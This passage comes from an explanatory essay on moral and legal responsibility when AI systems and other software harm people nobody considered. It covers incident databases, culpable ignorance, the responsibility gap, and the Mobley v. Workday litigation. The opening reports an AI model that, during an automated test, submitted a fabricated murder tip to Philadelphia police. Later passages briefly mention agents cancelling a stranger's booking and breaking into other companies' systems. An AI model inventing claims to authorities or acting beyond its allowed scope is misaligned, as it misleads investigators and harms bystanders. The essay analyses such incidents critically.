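Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had sent police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report. In an automated test in July, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It told the model not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

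One of the pages described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. Philadelphia police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

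This incident too is better described as an error than as correct compliance. The model was carrying out an assigned task, and its instructions did not forbid it to fill in forms, but Anthropic called the action unintended and presumably had no use for a false tip. A false lead in a murder case is also arguably destructive, since it could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at someone who lives nearby. Like the penalty for breaking a vase discussed earlier, the list of prohibitions covered the dangers that someone had thought of and missed another.

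The incident put the police, the victim's family and anyone on the street who might have attracted suspicion at risk. The spam filter probably prevented serious harm to them. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour. It could have tested the model on copies of websites from the start.

### How databases classify incidents

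The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists Bird as the person who deployed the agent and, separately, the removed gym member as one of those harmed, which helps researchers study harm to third parties. Its two sources are the ABC report and Bird's deleted post. Both depend largely on Bird, so neither independently confirms the other.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to describe and classify incidents, and says its entries do not represent its official views. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* attributes the harm to misuse of the AI system, whereas ASD emphasised that Bird had not intended the result. The entry lists the affected stakeholders as "consumers" and "business". Bird and the person who lost their place are both consumers of the gym, so these categories don't distinguish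 an agent's user from a stranger the agent harmed.

The monitor can also be inconsistent within a single entry. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) says in its summary that no direct harm had yet occurred, but refers to violations of labour rights when explaining the classification. Anyone counting harmful incidents would get a different total depending on which statement they used.

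*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The collection depends on what companies choose to publish, so these counts are better evidence of which companies publish such details than of whose agents behave worst. METR adds that the public information about an incident is often very limited.

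### Which incidents become public

One well-documented incident can show that a type of harm is possible. AI Village provides the best evidence of the four because anyone can check the logs, and several recipients complained under their own names. But four incidents cannot show how common any type of harm is. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers will usually refuse to do what Bird's agent did. Readers cannot use incident reports to test his claim because people seldom report a refusal or an uneventful booking.

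Calculating how often agents wrongly cancel someone's booking requires knowing what share of those cancellations becomes public, as well as the total number of bookings. Suppose agents make a million gym bookings and the public hears of one wrongful cancellation. The rate would be one in a million if every such cancellation became public, but one in a thousand if only one in a thousand did.

News value affects which incidents people hear about. Sage did not change its instructions after the 300 emails to charities and journalists, but it did within about a day of the Christmas emails, which reached some of the best-known programmers in the world. The gym incident happened in April and became news in August, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were disclosing that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems.

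Victims also need to know that an AI agent was involved. Pike knew because the email named the model and included a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. The person removed from the waiting list may have blamed the gym or thought they had pressed the wrong button. The Philadelphia police learned the source of their tip from Anthropic. Mona's emails to the licensing department used human names, so the officials had less reason to suspect an agent.

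Harm from an agent that followed its instructions correctly is especially likely to go unreported, because the operator has no reason to complain. Bird says he objected to what his agent did, and he later spoke to a journalist. A user pleased to move up the list would probably have kept quiet, and the stranger would still have lost the place without learning why.

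## Moral responsibility for people nobody considered

A stranger who did learn why they had lost out to somebody's AI system would probably want to know whom to blame. When the system followed its instructions correctly, everyone involved seems to have an excuse, and together the excuses make an argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and knew what they were doing.
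2. The operator did not know that the system would affect the victim.
3. The developer did not choose the goal.
4. The system is not a moral agent.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze describes a similar puzzle in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. The argument is incomplete because it leaves out other people, such as the user or someone who reviewed the system before deployment. These people usually excuse themselves by saying they played a small part.

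The claim that the system is not a moral agent is the easiest to accept. Porter, Ryan and colleagues defend it in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), arguing that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise. Language models sometimes refuse instructions, as they did in the tax experiment, which may weaken that argument. But even if a system were a moral agent, that would not excuse anyone else, just as an employee's ability to refuse a harmful order does not excuse the manager who gave it.

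Developers often do not choose the goal, but this proves little because they can still control the means. The company that made the grocer's ordering software did not tell the grocer to cut costs, but it did decide that the software could change an order minutes before the deadline. The argument therefore depends mainly on what the operator knew and how much control anyone had.

### When ignorance is a poor excuse

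Ignorance is often a good excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give the example of someone who sweetens a cup of tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. The excuse is much weaker if the person should have found out. Philosophers call this *culpable ignorance*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John didn't know what the button did, but he may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread. Holly Smith calls such an earlier failure a *benighting act*, because it leaves a person unaware that something they do later is wrong. The grocer's benighting act would be switching on the software without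 asking any supplier how long its goods take to make.

Philosophers disagree about when someone is to blame for a benighting act, an earlier act or omission that left them ignorant. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, calls the two main positions volitionism and attributionism. Volitionists say we are to blame for our ignorance only if we knew we needed to find out more. Attributionists say we are to blame whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

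Gideon Rosen's version of volitionism starts from the idea that we cannot simply decide what to believe. If John is to blame for his ignorance, it must be because of something he did, such as throwing the booklet away. But the same test applies to that act. If he didn't realise that he ought to read the booklet, we have to look for a still earlier failure that explains why. On this view, John is to blame only if at some point he knew the relevant facts, knew that what he was doing was wrong all things considered, and did it anyway. Rosen thinks it is very hard to tell whether this ever happened, and that we should therefore be much slower to blame people.

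On Rosen's view, a grocer who thought "I really ought to ring the suppliers" and didn't bother may well be to blame, but a grocer who never thought of it is not, unless an earlier knowing failure explains why. Awkwardly, this means that the less operators think about other people, the better their excuse. Rosen could reply that deliberately avoiding a question is itself a knowing failure. That reply would cover an operator who chooses not to find out, but not one who has bought software for twenty years without once thinking about suppliers.

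Some philosophers still require awareness for blame, but less of it. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can be to blame if they think an act may well be wrong and do it anyway. Philosophers also disagree about how specific the awareness must be. On one view, John is to blame only if he foresaw that Mary might break her arm, while on another it is enough that he thought somebody might get hurt. This matters for omitted stakeholders because an operator can know that a system will probably harm someone without having any idea whom. Most employers in the hiring survey knew that their software rejected some people who could do the job. On the more general standard, they knew enough for blame to be possible, even if they had never thought about carers.

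William FitzPatrick argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that ignorance can be culpable even if no knowing failure led to it. He thinks it is culpable when a person could reasonably have been expected to do better and failed through a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who believes that his methods are acceptable. Neil Levy objects that Potter sees no reason to question his outlook, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. The objection seems weaker in the grocer's case, because he doesn't need a new moral outlook to ask how long yoghurt takes to make.

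Other philosophers hold that blame depends on whether an act shows a lack of proper concern for other people. Most of them also require the person to know the facts, so their view may not cover an operator who never considered the victim. If the grocer had no idea that the jars were already in the cold store, cutting the order did not express contempt for the dairy. Angela Smith disagrees, because she thinks that even forgetting a friend's birthday can reveal too little concern. If she is right, the questions the grocer asked are evidence of how much the grocer cared about the people affected. A grocer who checked how the software would affect customers and staff, but not suppliers, looks indifferent to suppliers, while one who checked nothing may just have been in a hurry.

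George Sher thinks people can be to blame without awareness or ill will. In his example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone for a few minutes, but a row at the school lasts for hours and she forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. She meant no harm, and leaving the dog for a few minutes was not wrong. Sher still thinks she is to blame, because she should have remembered and was able to. Levy and the philosopher Matthew Talbert suspect that the bad outcome distorts our judgment in such cases. But a 2019 study by Murray and colleagues suggested that people judging blame mainly consider whether the person had a fair opportunity to remember.

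It is better to judge operators by what they could reasonably have found out than by what they were thinking at the time. A crisis distracted Alessandra, but someone deploying a system has usually had weeks to ask questions. Hindsight can still distort the judgment, because "how long does the yoghurt take?" seems like an obvious question only after 150 jars have gone unsold.

The test also needs a limit, since nobody can consult everyone a system might affect. The effort we expect should rise with the likely harm and fall with the cost of asking. Ringing a regular supplier is cheap, while finding every driver whom a delivery lorry might delay is not. If asking would not have revealed the problem, the failure to ask didn't cause the harm, though it may still show carelessness. (Courts have their own tests of what someone should have foreseen.)

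### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. For example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns their house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

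Matthias argues that this rule breaks down when machines learn while people are using them. He imagines a robot dog that learns it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents who switched it on could not have predicted that it would. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. He calls this a *responsibility gap*.

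The robot dog also illustrates omission, because it was improving its performance and nothing in that goal protected the child. But many harms from correct compliance fall under the ordinary rule. If an employer tells software to reject everyone with a six-month career gap, the software is working as specified when it does so, and by Matthias's reasoning the employer answers for the result. His argument is stronger for the delivery of job adverts, where the software learns from clicks whom to show a vacancy to.

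Zoe Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people sometimes lose both control and knowledge of what a system is doing, but argues that someone is still responsible. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink and drive. Porter similarly traces responsibility for a system's actions back to the decision to delegate a task to it. The people who hand over the task, the developers who set the system's limits, and the regulators who approve it all share in that decision.

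Starting something doesn't make a person responsible for everything that follows. Someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter thinks delegation is different because the system acts in a person's place and with their authority, so the person is responsible for the results as if they had acted themselves.

A person can have to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. Porter says that people who delegate escape blame only if they were not negligent, considered moral questions such as whether the risk falls unfairly on some people, and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. In one of her examples, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car when it hits a child who has run into the road. Porter treats a shopping trip as morally neutral, so it does not meet the last condition.

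This is very strict. If Jacinta had been driving carefully herself and hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car, few people would blame her. Porter replies that she gives up control when she delegates the driving, and that the car can cause kinds of harm that a human driver would not. But if the car is safer overall than Jacinta's own driving, it seems odd to blame her for using it.

Porter's weaker claim, that people who delegate have to answer for the results, is more convincing. Under it, the grocer cannot just say that the software cut the order. Whether the grocer is also to blame still depends on whether the grocer's ignorance was culpable. The drunk driver knew that drinking makes driving dangerous, but the grocer may not have realised that handing over the ordering put anyone at risk.

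Porter also limits her account to people whom a system harms directly and sets aside those "simply indirectly affected". The dairy and a rejected job applicant probably count as directly harmed. People who live on a street that a navigation app fills with traffic are harder to classify, because drivers decide whether to follow the route. Many omitted stakeholders are in a similar position.

### Many hands and the nearest human

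Even if somebody had enough control and knowledge, it may be hard to say who. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed *many hands* among four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which revisits the four barriers for machine learning, describes it as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility when several people caused an outcome. (The others are treating faults as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.)

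One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers, managers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of the key individuals was hard to see.

When many people contribute to a harm, it is harder to find out who did what, but that doesn't reduce everyone's blame to a small fraction. Porter and colleagues recommend counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. By that test, the grocer's decision to use the software and the developer's decision to allow late changes both caused the dairy's loss. Blame also doesn't have to add up to 100%. If two lifeguards each see a swimmer in trouble and leave the rescue to the other, each is more than half to blame.

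Large teams overlook outsiders especially easily because each member can assume that considering them is somebody else's job. If nobody was assigned that job, the best candidate for blame is whoever divided up the work.

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A worker in a *moral crumple zone* had little control over the system but takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

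Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which operators made worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a critical tank, and managers had tolerated a troublesome pipe for weeks. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. It later emerged that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and that Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was controlling the car.

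These cases show that workers can be blamed unfairly, but not how often this happens. Elish chose famous accidents, and she notes that press coverage of the Therac-25 blamed the computer. She claims only that the workers received too much of the blame, not that they did nothing wrong.

Her account suggests that when a harm involves no crash or explosion, there may be no investigation, so stakeholders who were left out will complain to whoever answers the phone. At the shop, that is the assistant. AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that workers in this position quietly correct a system's mistakes, which makes the system look more reliable than it is. An assistant who rings suppliers to soften the effect of late changes may be hiding the problem from the grocer.

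### The dairy's loss, with one fact changed at a time

Suppose a developer sells the ordering software to hundreds of shops, with no setting for how much notice suppliers need. Before using the software, the grocer pays a consultant to review it, but only for budgeting errors and food safety. The assistant sees each order the morning after the software finishes changing it. Late changes save the shop £200 a week and cost the dairy £60, and nobody has complained yet.

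| | Could they have foreseen the loss? | Could they have prevented it? | What do they gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer (operator) | Yes, by asking the dairy | Yes, by promising to pay for finished jars | £200 a week |
| Developer | In general, but not for this dairy | Yes, by adding a setting | A fixed subscription |
| Assistant (user) | No | No | Nothing |
| Consultant (reviewer) | Yes, by asking about suppliers | Only by advising the grocer | A fixed fee |

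The grocer is most to blame, because one phone call would have revealed the problem. The developer deserves some blame too, since a company that serves hundreds of shops should expect some of their suppliers to make goods to order. The consultant could have pointed out that the review ignored suppliers, but the grocer had not asked about them. The assistant is not to blame.

**Foresight.** Now suppose the dairy once told the grocer it could make yoghurt overnight, but has since changed its process without telling the grocer. The grocer had a good reason not to ask again, so it is no longer to blame. The developer's position is unchanged, because it never knew anything about this dairy.

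Suppose instead that at ten to six the software shows the assistant each cut and asks for approval. The assistant can now prevent the loss with one click, but still doesn't know that the jars are finished, so is only slightly more to blame. The assistant is, however, likely to become a crumple zone and take the blame for others, because the grocer can now say that a member of staff approved the order.

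If the developer receives a tenth of the shop's savings, it earns £20 a week from the late changes. It therefore has more reason to check where the savings come from, and a weaker case for leaving the dairy to bear the cost. The payment doesn't automatically make the developer more to blame, because it gives the developer no new knowledge.

Suppose the dairy's driver tells the assistant about the unsold jars. If the assistant passes this on and the grocer does nothing, the grocer can no longer plead ignorance, and the case becomes one of disregard or a trade-off. If the assistant keeps quiet, some of the blame moves to the assistant, though less if the grocer is known to dislike complaints. If the driver had told the consultant during the review, the narrow brief would be a poor excuse for not mentioning the jars, since that would have taken one sentence. Rosen and his critics come closest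 to agreeing about people who ignore a warning, although Rosen would still ask whether they realised that ignoring it was wrong.

### Repairing harm without blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against confusing responsibility with liability, especially the legal duty to compensate. An operator may owe compensation for a harm even if nobody was at fault.

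Suppose the grocer did ask, and the dairy replied that a nearby school bought any spare jars, whatever the label. In the week the order is cut, a burst pipe closes the school. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the dairy still loses £60.

Matthias says that society holds nobody responsible for accidents that are nobody's fault and shares the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance. His example is a Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. But the rover belonged to the space agency that sent it. If nobody takes responsibility for the jars, the dairy bears the cost even though it did not choose the software, while the shop keeps its saving.

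Goetze explains why someone might have to put things right without being to blame. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, we expect the parents to apologise, explain and help to fix it, even though we don't blame them as if they had thrown the ball. Goetze thinks developers and the organisations that deploy systems have a similar connection to what their systems do, so they should explain a system's decisions, apologise to the people it harms and correct its mistakes. If nobody can explain how a system decides, they should replace it.

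The comparison isn't perfect, since parents don't usually have children for financial gain. If anything, profit gives an operator a stronger duty than a parent's, because the same arrangement produced both the saving and the loss. The grocer could pay the dairy £60 from the £200 weekly saving and still be £140 better off. Nissenbaum made a related proposal in the 1990s, that software developers should be strictly liable for their products, meaning liable even when they have done nothing wrong.

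Repair involves more than money. The dairy also needs the grocer to change the deadline, or the same thing could happen the next time the school closes. An employer who discovers that a filter rejected carers could reopen their applications, which would help the carers more than an apology. Because people who were left out often don't know what happened to them, the operator may first have to find them. The gym could have told the member who lost first place on the waiting list what had happened and given that place back, whether or not the gym was at fault.

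## Legal liability when a system followed its instructions

The grocer may well morally owe the dairy £60 and an apology, but a court would not necessarily order either. To win a negligence claim, a person normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the law compensates their kind of loss. The fact that the software followed its instructions doesn't settle any of these points.

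### Whom a careful person must have in mind

In Britain and much of the Commonwealth, the modern law of negligence starts from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue said that a friend had bought her a ginger beer in a café in Paisley, that the remains of a snail came out of the bottle, and that she fell ill. Because her friend had paid, Donoghue had no contract with the café, so she sued the manufacturer. The House of Lords held by three to two that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to a consumer it has never dealt with. Lord Atkin explained that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that they ought to have that person in mind. (Nobody ever proved that there was a snail. The judges assumed that Donoghue's story was true in order to decide whether she had a claim, and the case later settled.)

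"Ought" means the test is whom a reasonable manufacturer would have thought of, so a manufacturer can't use as a defence that it never thought about the people drinking from its bottles. The law is stricter here than Rosen's view of culpable ignorance, which excuses people who never knowingly did anything wrong.

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court dealt with a victim whom nobody would have expected. Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. The court ruled four to three that the railway was not liable to her. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards may have been careless towards the man, but that nothing about his package suggested danger to a woman standing so far away. William Andrews, who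 dissented, thought that careless people owe a duty to everyone, and that courts should limit liability by asking how closely the harm was connected to the act.

Most omitted stakeholders are easier to foresee than Palsgraf was. A defendant need only foresee that somebody in the victim's position might be hurt, not who the victim would be. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen digging a trench had left a long-handled hammer across the pavement as a barrier. Sighted people could see it, but a blind man fell over it and lost his hearing. The board had considered pedestrians but overlooked blind ones, like the employer who considers applicants but overlooks the carers among them. The House of Lords held the board liable because about one person in 500 was blind, many blind people walked alone, and a light fence would have protected them.

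The dairy's loss is easy to foresee too, but it is purely financial, because the yoghurt was unsold rather than damaged. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's digger cut off the power to a factory in Birmingham. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches that it couldn't melt during the power cut. English courts limit recovery in this way partly because financial losses can spread to a very large number of people, and most American states have a similar rule.

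The dairy could sue for breach of contract instead, but the shop's terms allow changes until six o'clock, and the software made its changes at ten to six.

### When instructions are an excuse

In much of the United States, a maker that follows a buyer's design can use the *contract-specifications defence*. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, explains that a contractor does not have to judge the buyer's plans. If the design turns out to be unsafe, the contractor is liable only if the design was so obviously bad that a competent contractor would have seen a grave danger.

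In *Hunt v. Blasius* (1978), passengers in a car that had hit a highway signpost in Illinois sued the contractors responsible for the post, arguing that it should have given way on impact. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the passengers, who were third parties, because the contractors had followed the state's design and it was not so obviously dangerous that no competent contractor would have used it.

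Not every state accepts the defence in all cases. In *Michalko v. Cooke Color & Chemical* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that rebuilt an industrial press to the press owner's plans could still be strictly liable for leaving out a safety device.

The defence would suit a programmer the grocer had hired to write ordering software to a detailed plan. It fits less well in the usual case, where a developer designs the product and the buyer only chooses the settings. If the defence succeeds, the victim can still try to sue whoever wrote the specification.

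The rule for legal agents seems to be the opposite. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a person who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) remains liable even if they acted for someone else with that person's authority. A van driver who speeds on the boss's orders and hits a cyclist is liable along with the boss. Innocence is not always a defence either. In *Hollins v Fowler* (1875), Liverpool cotton brokers bought cotton for a client without knowing that the seller had obtained it by fraud. The House of Lords made them pay the true owner, a stranger they had no reason to think of.

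The two rules are compatible because a legal agent is liable to a third party only for breaching a duty that the agent itself owed to that person. The Illinois contractors breached no such duty, because they reasonably relied on the state's engineers. Following instructions can therefore be evidence that someone took care, but it doesn't excuse carelessness.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as a legal agent, because a program cannot owe duties or pay damages. When an AI agent harms a stranger, any liability therefore falls on the people and companies involved. American courts are now considering, in a case about hiring, whether the company that supplied the software can be a legal agent of its customers.

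### Discrimination without intent

The case depends on disparate impact law, which makes employers liable for harm they did not intend. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. The US Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Disparate impact is the American counterpart of the indirect discrimination in the Dutch and French findings against Meta.

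Under Title VII, the part of the Act that covers employment, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group, such as women. The employer can then justify the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. (In age cases the employer has an easier task, and need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.)

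The last step resembles the design question in the first section. An applicant challenging a career-gap filter could propose that the employer ask for years of experience instead of employment dates. Nobody has to show whether the employer thought about women.

However, the law protects only listed groups, and carers are not one of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women who could do a job apply for it, and 5 of the men and 15 of the women have long career gaps. A filter that rejects applicants with long gaps lets through 95 men and 85 women. The women's pass rate is 89% of the men's, while under US federal guidelines from 1978 a rate generally has to be below 80% to count as evidence of a discriminatory effect. A court might still accept that the difference was too large to be due to chance, so the women have an arguable case. The five rejected men have no case, because the filter puts women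 at a disadvantage, not men. In Britain, a 2024 change in the law means the men could claim if they had suffered the same disadvantage as the women.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not include enough facts, and he filed a fuller one.

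American discrimination statutes apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that employers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, which made Workday their legal agent and directly liable for any discrimination.

Rita Lin, a judge at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, accepted the theory on 12 July 2024, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true, as the House of Lords did with Donoghue's allegation about the snail. Lin therefore decided only that Workday could be liable if Mobley was right about its software.

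Lin reasoned that if an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others instead of applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

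Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. The lawyer agreed that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin pointed out that, unless the vendor was liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be.

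Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found candidates for employers. She did not decide his third theory, that Workday was an indirect employer, meaning a company that interferes in someone's relationship with the direct employer. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool disadvantages a group is different from wanting it to. Only his disparate impact claims survived. To show a disparity, Mobley relied on the number of his rejections and the variety of employers, and Lin noted that Workday was the "common denominator".

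Under her distinction, an employer who tells software to reject anyone with a six-month gap in employment is using it much like a spreadsheet, so the employer would have to answer for the rule and the vendor probably would not. As with the contract-specifications defence, a vendor is safer from liability the more literally its product follows the customer's instructions.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends Lin's approach. A legal agent must be subject to its principal's control, and Chang argues that employers have a right of control even though they cannot see how Workday's software scores people. They can reconfigure a feature, switch it off, overrule it or end the contract. For tools that only make recommendations, Chang would ask whether recruiters really exercise judgment or almost always follow the software.

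This is a sensible test, but Chang treats Workday as a company that rejects applicants before any human sees their files, which Mobley alleges and Workday denies. If Workday is right, its tools belong in the harder category, and the outcome would depend on how each employer's recruiters used them.

### The ruling on older applicants

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. The standard of proof was low, and the only consequence was that applicants would receive a notice about the case. Lin excluded anyone screened solely by criteria an employer had chosen, for the same reason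 as in her spreadsheet example.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. Lin answered that this count did not account for the limits on who could join, and that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

She also held that applicants could ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified or would have got the job, because their alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. They therefore don't have to prove that a particular person missed out on a particular job, which was a difficulty for the advert audits. Applicants who want damages may still have to show that they could have competed for the job.

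### Claims and evidence in 2026

Workday next argued that the age discrimination statute allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026. The trade publication HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have read the statute as Workday does. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the argument was weak and the ruling changed little, but the disagreement between courts means a later appeal could matter a great deal. Lin refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

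In March Lin also dismissed a disability claim by a woman who had survived cancer and has asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software could disadvantage her. The applicants' lawyers amended the complaint to allege that the tools can treat medical leave and interruptions in employment as signs of poor health. On 22 June, Lin let the amended claim go ahead. She also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe both rulings in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. If the applicants prove the disability claim, people whose career gaps come from illness would have a remedy that people with gaps for other reasons might not.

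Applicants suing Workday will find it hard to prove bias. On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the results of its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the results were confidential. She also found that Workday did not control its customers' data on applicants, although some customers had told the plaintiffs' lawyers to get the data from Workday.

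Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend having lawyers direct tests of whether a company's software disadvantages a group, so that the tests stay confidential. This gives companies less reason to fear testing, but it also means that a company can learn of a disadvantage while the people affected have no way to find out.

### What Workday told the court in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday described itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It said customers turn on and configure each feature and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately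 for each job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people in the age group.

Workday also compared the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features with nearly 500 that had not. The applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This counts against their claim, since a discriminatory tool ought to make some difference, but most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. If a tool cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 3%, they would lose one interview per 100 applications on average, and would probably not notice.

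Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the applicants have not yet shown statistically that the software disadvantages older people. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would help Workday against a claim of intentional discrimination, but a tool that doesn't identify anyone's age can still disadvantage older applicants by using their graduation dates.

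Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone or that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 Lin questioned whether the applicants' lawyers could handle a class action, saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

### Fewer investigations, but the same statute

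On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability and required agencies to give such cases low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations.

One of them concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She alleged that the company's delivery quotas left drivers no time to use a toilet, and that this was harder on women. Such a quota could be a clear case of omission if whoever set it considered only parcels. Cross sued the EEOC for dropping her case. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2025, ruling that she had no standing to challenge the agency's choice of investigations, and suggested that she could sue Amazon directly.

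Cross could do that because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII still allows private claims. But private lawsuits are a poor substitute for investigations when people don't know they have grounds to sue. An EEOC investigator can demand a company's records before anyone goes to court, while a rejected applicant usually has to sue to get them.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's October 2025 rules define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated system, as Chang describes. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). Mills calls it the strictest provision of its kind in the country. The law may change less than that suggests, because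 employers already could not escape a disparate-impact claim just by saying that software had made the decision. It should mainly spare applicants from having to argue this point.

### Injuries and the EU's Product Liability Directive

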